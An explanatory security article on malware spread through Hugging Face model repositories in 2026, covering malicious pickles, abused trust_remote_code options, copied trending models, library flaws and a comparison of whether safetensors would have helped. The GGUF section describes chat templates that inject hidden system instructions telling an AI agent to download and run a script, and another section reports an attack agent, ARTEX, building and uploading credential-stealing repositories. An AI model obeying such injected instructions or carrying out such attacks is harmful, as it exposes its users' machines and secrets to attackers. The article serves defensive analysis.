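Some models need Python code that no library contains yet. Their makers publish this code in the same repository as the weights, so that people who want to try a new kind of network don't have to program its architecture again. Hugging Face's libraries run the code if the user sets the option trust_remote_code to True. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%.

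Once the user agrees, though, the code can do anything a malicious pickle could. Starting in September 2026, an attacker exploited this with imitations of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security, the firm that investigated, found 31 repositories from seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test models and targeted people who run language models on servers with graphics processors. The malicious code ran before any model loaded.

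The repositories had over 32,000 downloads. One called qwen2-tiny accounted for 28,412 of them and contained no model. It installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and some versions opened a remote shell. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

There is some evidence of real victims, and it is firmer than any in the earlier reports on malicious pickles. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

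The hub's scanners from Protect AI and JFrog missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, not for what the Python code would do. Siddiq and colleagues had already run ClamAV, Picklescan, ModelScan and a fourth scanner on repositories with custom code, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading. Most such code is presumably harmless, so some of these results may have been correct, but these scanners mainly examine model files.

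An attacker can also ask people to run a script. In May 2026 a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached Hugging Face's list of trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a page copied almost word for word from the original, with a script that installed a program that stole data from Windows computers. Victims had to run the script themselves, so the attack needed neither pickle nor trust_remote_code.

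A safe weights format would not have stopped either campaign.

### The agent that leaked its own keys

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a set of repositories and said it had high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested them. The agent was ARTEX, a tool for attacking computer systems, and nobody has identified the person directing it. Criminals have also used ARTEX to steal passwords and signing certificates, as Ofonagoro describes in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (2026).

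One repository, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, posed as a version of Meta's Llama model but held a program for stealing access keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of JFrog's findings, the program could start in three ways:

- The repository included Python code, which would run if the user had allowed it.
- Two of its files were malicious pickles containing the same program.
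- Its chat template, a small program that prepares text for the model, tried to break out of the restricted environment where such templates normally run. Hugging Face's Transformers library blocks this, but some servers that run models have no such restriction.

Pickle was one of the routes, but PyTorch's default loader would have blocked it. Safetensors would also have blocked only that route, so a user who had agreed to run the repository's code would still have had their keys stolen.

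The program ran on the machine that had uploaded it fourteen seconds earlier. It collected that machine's secrets, including an access key for OpenAI's models, a database password and the agent's list of tasks, and posted them to Hugging Face. From these, JFrog learned that the agent was also running a phishing server.

Five hours later the account, now renamed, published mistral-7b-utterance. This repository had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for settings that seem to belong to one system for running models, which suggests that the attacker had a specific target.

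Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim. Only two of them posed as language models. Nine tested how a loader handled malformed files, and the names of the other two suggest they were for storing stolen data.

### Hidden instructions in GGUF models

Chat templates were the main route in a case published three days later. A language model reads one continuous piece of text, which the template assembles from the user's messages. A template can therefore add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Programs that run GGUF models usually prevent a template from accessing the operating system, but they don't stop it from adding text.

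*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day, though the title wrongly presents this as the number of victims.

An account called timdedid published three of the models. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the user had allowed the agent to run commands and the model obeyed the instruction. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

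The Mir2k account's two models, which had 1,946 of the downloads, also had a remote-access trojan hidden in the model file. The template made the model begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan. The trojan started only if the user ran that command, not when the file was loaded. Once running, it could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

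Safetensors would have helped against the trojan that Mir2k put after the weights, because its loader rejects a file with extra data there. But models in safetensors also have chat templates, in a separate file, so the timdedid attack would have worked just as well with safetensors weights. An attacker could also use a template to request a command that fetches a trojan from elsewhere.

Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that instructions could be hidden in GGUF templates. Düzgün found no earlier report of anyone combining such instructions with a program hidden in the same file.

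### What the Malspark scan could miss

Malspark read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Malspark also looked for unexplained data in GGUF files. Düzgün doesn't present the scan as a search for malicious pickles or Python code, so the five models are not a count of everything malicious on the hub. Five in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000, far below the rate of one in 9,300 found for pickles in 2024, but the two searches had different targets.

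The scan's findings also depended on when it ran. Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and changed the templates on the 26th, the day of the scan. A check of the templates alone two days earlier would have found nothing wrong. The scan also missed the ARTEX repositories, because Hugging Face had already disabled them, and it didn't cover private models.

Hugging Face's own checks did not flag any of the five models. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the site's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models was listed as having nine billion weights, which would exceed 2 GB even at two bits each.

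By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen found that an identical copy of a timdedid file was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads.

### Flaws that skipped the user's permission

In the cases so far that didn't involve a pickle, the victim had to agree to run a repository's code, start a script, enter a command or give an agent access to the computer. Flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers library removed the need for that agreement. The library, which runs models that generate images, video and audio, has about seven million downloads a month.

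Like Transformers, diffusers is supposed to refuse a repository's code unless the user allows it. Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger* that the library checked for such code at one stage of loading and ran it at a later one. Because the two stages did not always examine the same thing, the later stage could run code that the check had not seen, without asking the user. An attacker could exploit one flaw through an ordinary load of a malicious repository. Another required the repository to change at the right moment, so an attacker could expect to catch only some of the people downloading a popular model.

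The user only had to load a model with an old version of the library. The code was in a separate file from the weights, so the attack could work even if all the weights were in safetensors.

Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports severity scores of 7.5 to 8.8 out of 10 for the bugs. Hugging Face released a corrected version of Diffusers about three months before Zaban and Shani published their account on 27 July. Their account describes demonstrations, not attacks on real users.

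Transformers was affected as well as Diffusers. In June Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file run code on a routine load, even with trust_remote_code turned off, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). Zaban and Shani also found that after a user had agreed to run a repository's code, Transformers could in some cases fetch a newer version that the user had not reviewed and run it with only a warning.

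### Is pickle the main fault?

| Case in 2026 | Route | What the user had to do | Would safetensors have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | Pickle | Load the file | Yes |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | Script | Run the script | No |
| Qwen2 imitations, from September | Code beside the model | Allow the code and load the model | No |
| ARTEX repositories, November | Code, pickles and a template | Allow the code, or use unprotected software | Only the pickles |
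| Mir2k, November | Template and hidden program | Run a command from the model | Only the hidden program |
| timdedid, November | Template | Let an agent run commands | No |
| Diffusers flaws, no known attack | Library flaw | Load a model with an old version | No |

The March case is the best recent evidence for treating pickle as the main problem. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that contained only a 10.2 KB pickle, which opened a remote shell as soon as the victim loaded it. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it.

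Pickle also exposes far more people than custom code does. About half of all repositories contained a pickle in mid-2024, while fewer than one in fifty has custom code. Most users could refuse all custom code and hardly notice, although they would lose some important models. Custom code also often loads pickles itself, so a user who avoids pickled weights may still open one. Siddiq and colleagues checked custom code with Semgrep, a program that looks for security weaknesses, and found that about 65% of the classified weaknesses on Hugging Face involved unsafe loading of saved data, mostly through pickle or PyTorch.

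The case for blaming trust in unvetted uploads rests on the attacks of 2026. The fake Privacy Filter, the Qwen2 imitations and the GGUF models had more than 230,000 downloads in total, compared with 108 for the March pickle. The exact ratio is unreliable, because automated requests inflate download counts and security firms publicise their most striking finds. But no change to the weights format would have prevented the Qwen2 campaign, the one with good evidence of victims.

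Some abuse of the hub doesn't involve models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) counts 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that host small applications) that promoted fake computer game cheats. In July, an intrusion into Hugging Face itself began with a malicious dataset, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Cornelißen recommends vetting the uploader rather than trusting the platform. Users should follow a link from the model maker's own website, check how long the account has been active, and keep using the exact version they have examined. This advice would probably have kept people away from most of the repositories in the table. Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks, since the malicious Privacy Filter copy was trending. A familiar account name is not enough either. Unit 42, a security research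 team, warns that programs may still request models from abandoned account names that an attacker has taken over.

But vetting accounts isn't enough, because few users can properly investigate a stranger's account, and a trusted account can be stolen. The Next Web (2026) points out that the hub's openness makes it both useful and vulnerable, so allowing only known organisations to publish would remove much of what people go there for.

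The trust explanation fits more of the 2026 cases, but pickle is easier to fix. Pickle and the diffusers flaws both let code run when the user has agreed only to load a model, and developers can correct that without judging anyone's reputation. The Qwen2 victims had allowed a stranger's code to run, so a better file format would not have protected them. Running such code in an isolated environment, without access to passwords or the wider network, would limit the damage, though Pluto Security found that the Qwen2 attacker later published a version that could break out of one common kind of isolation.
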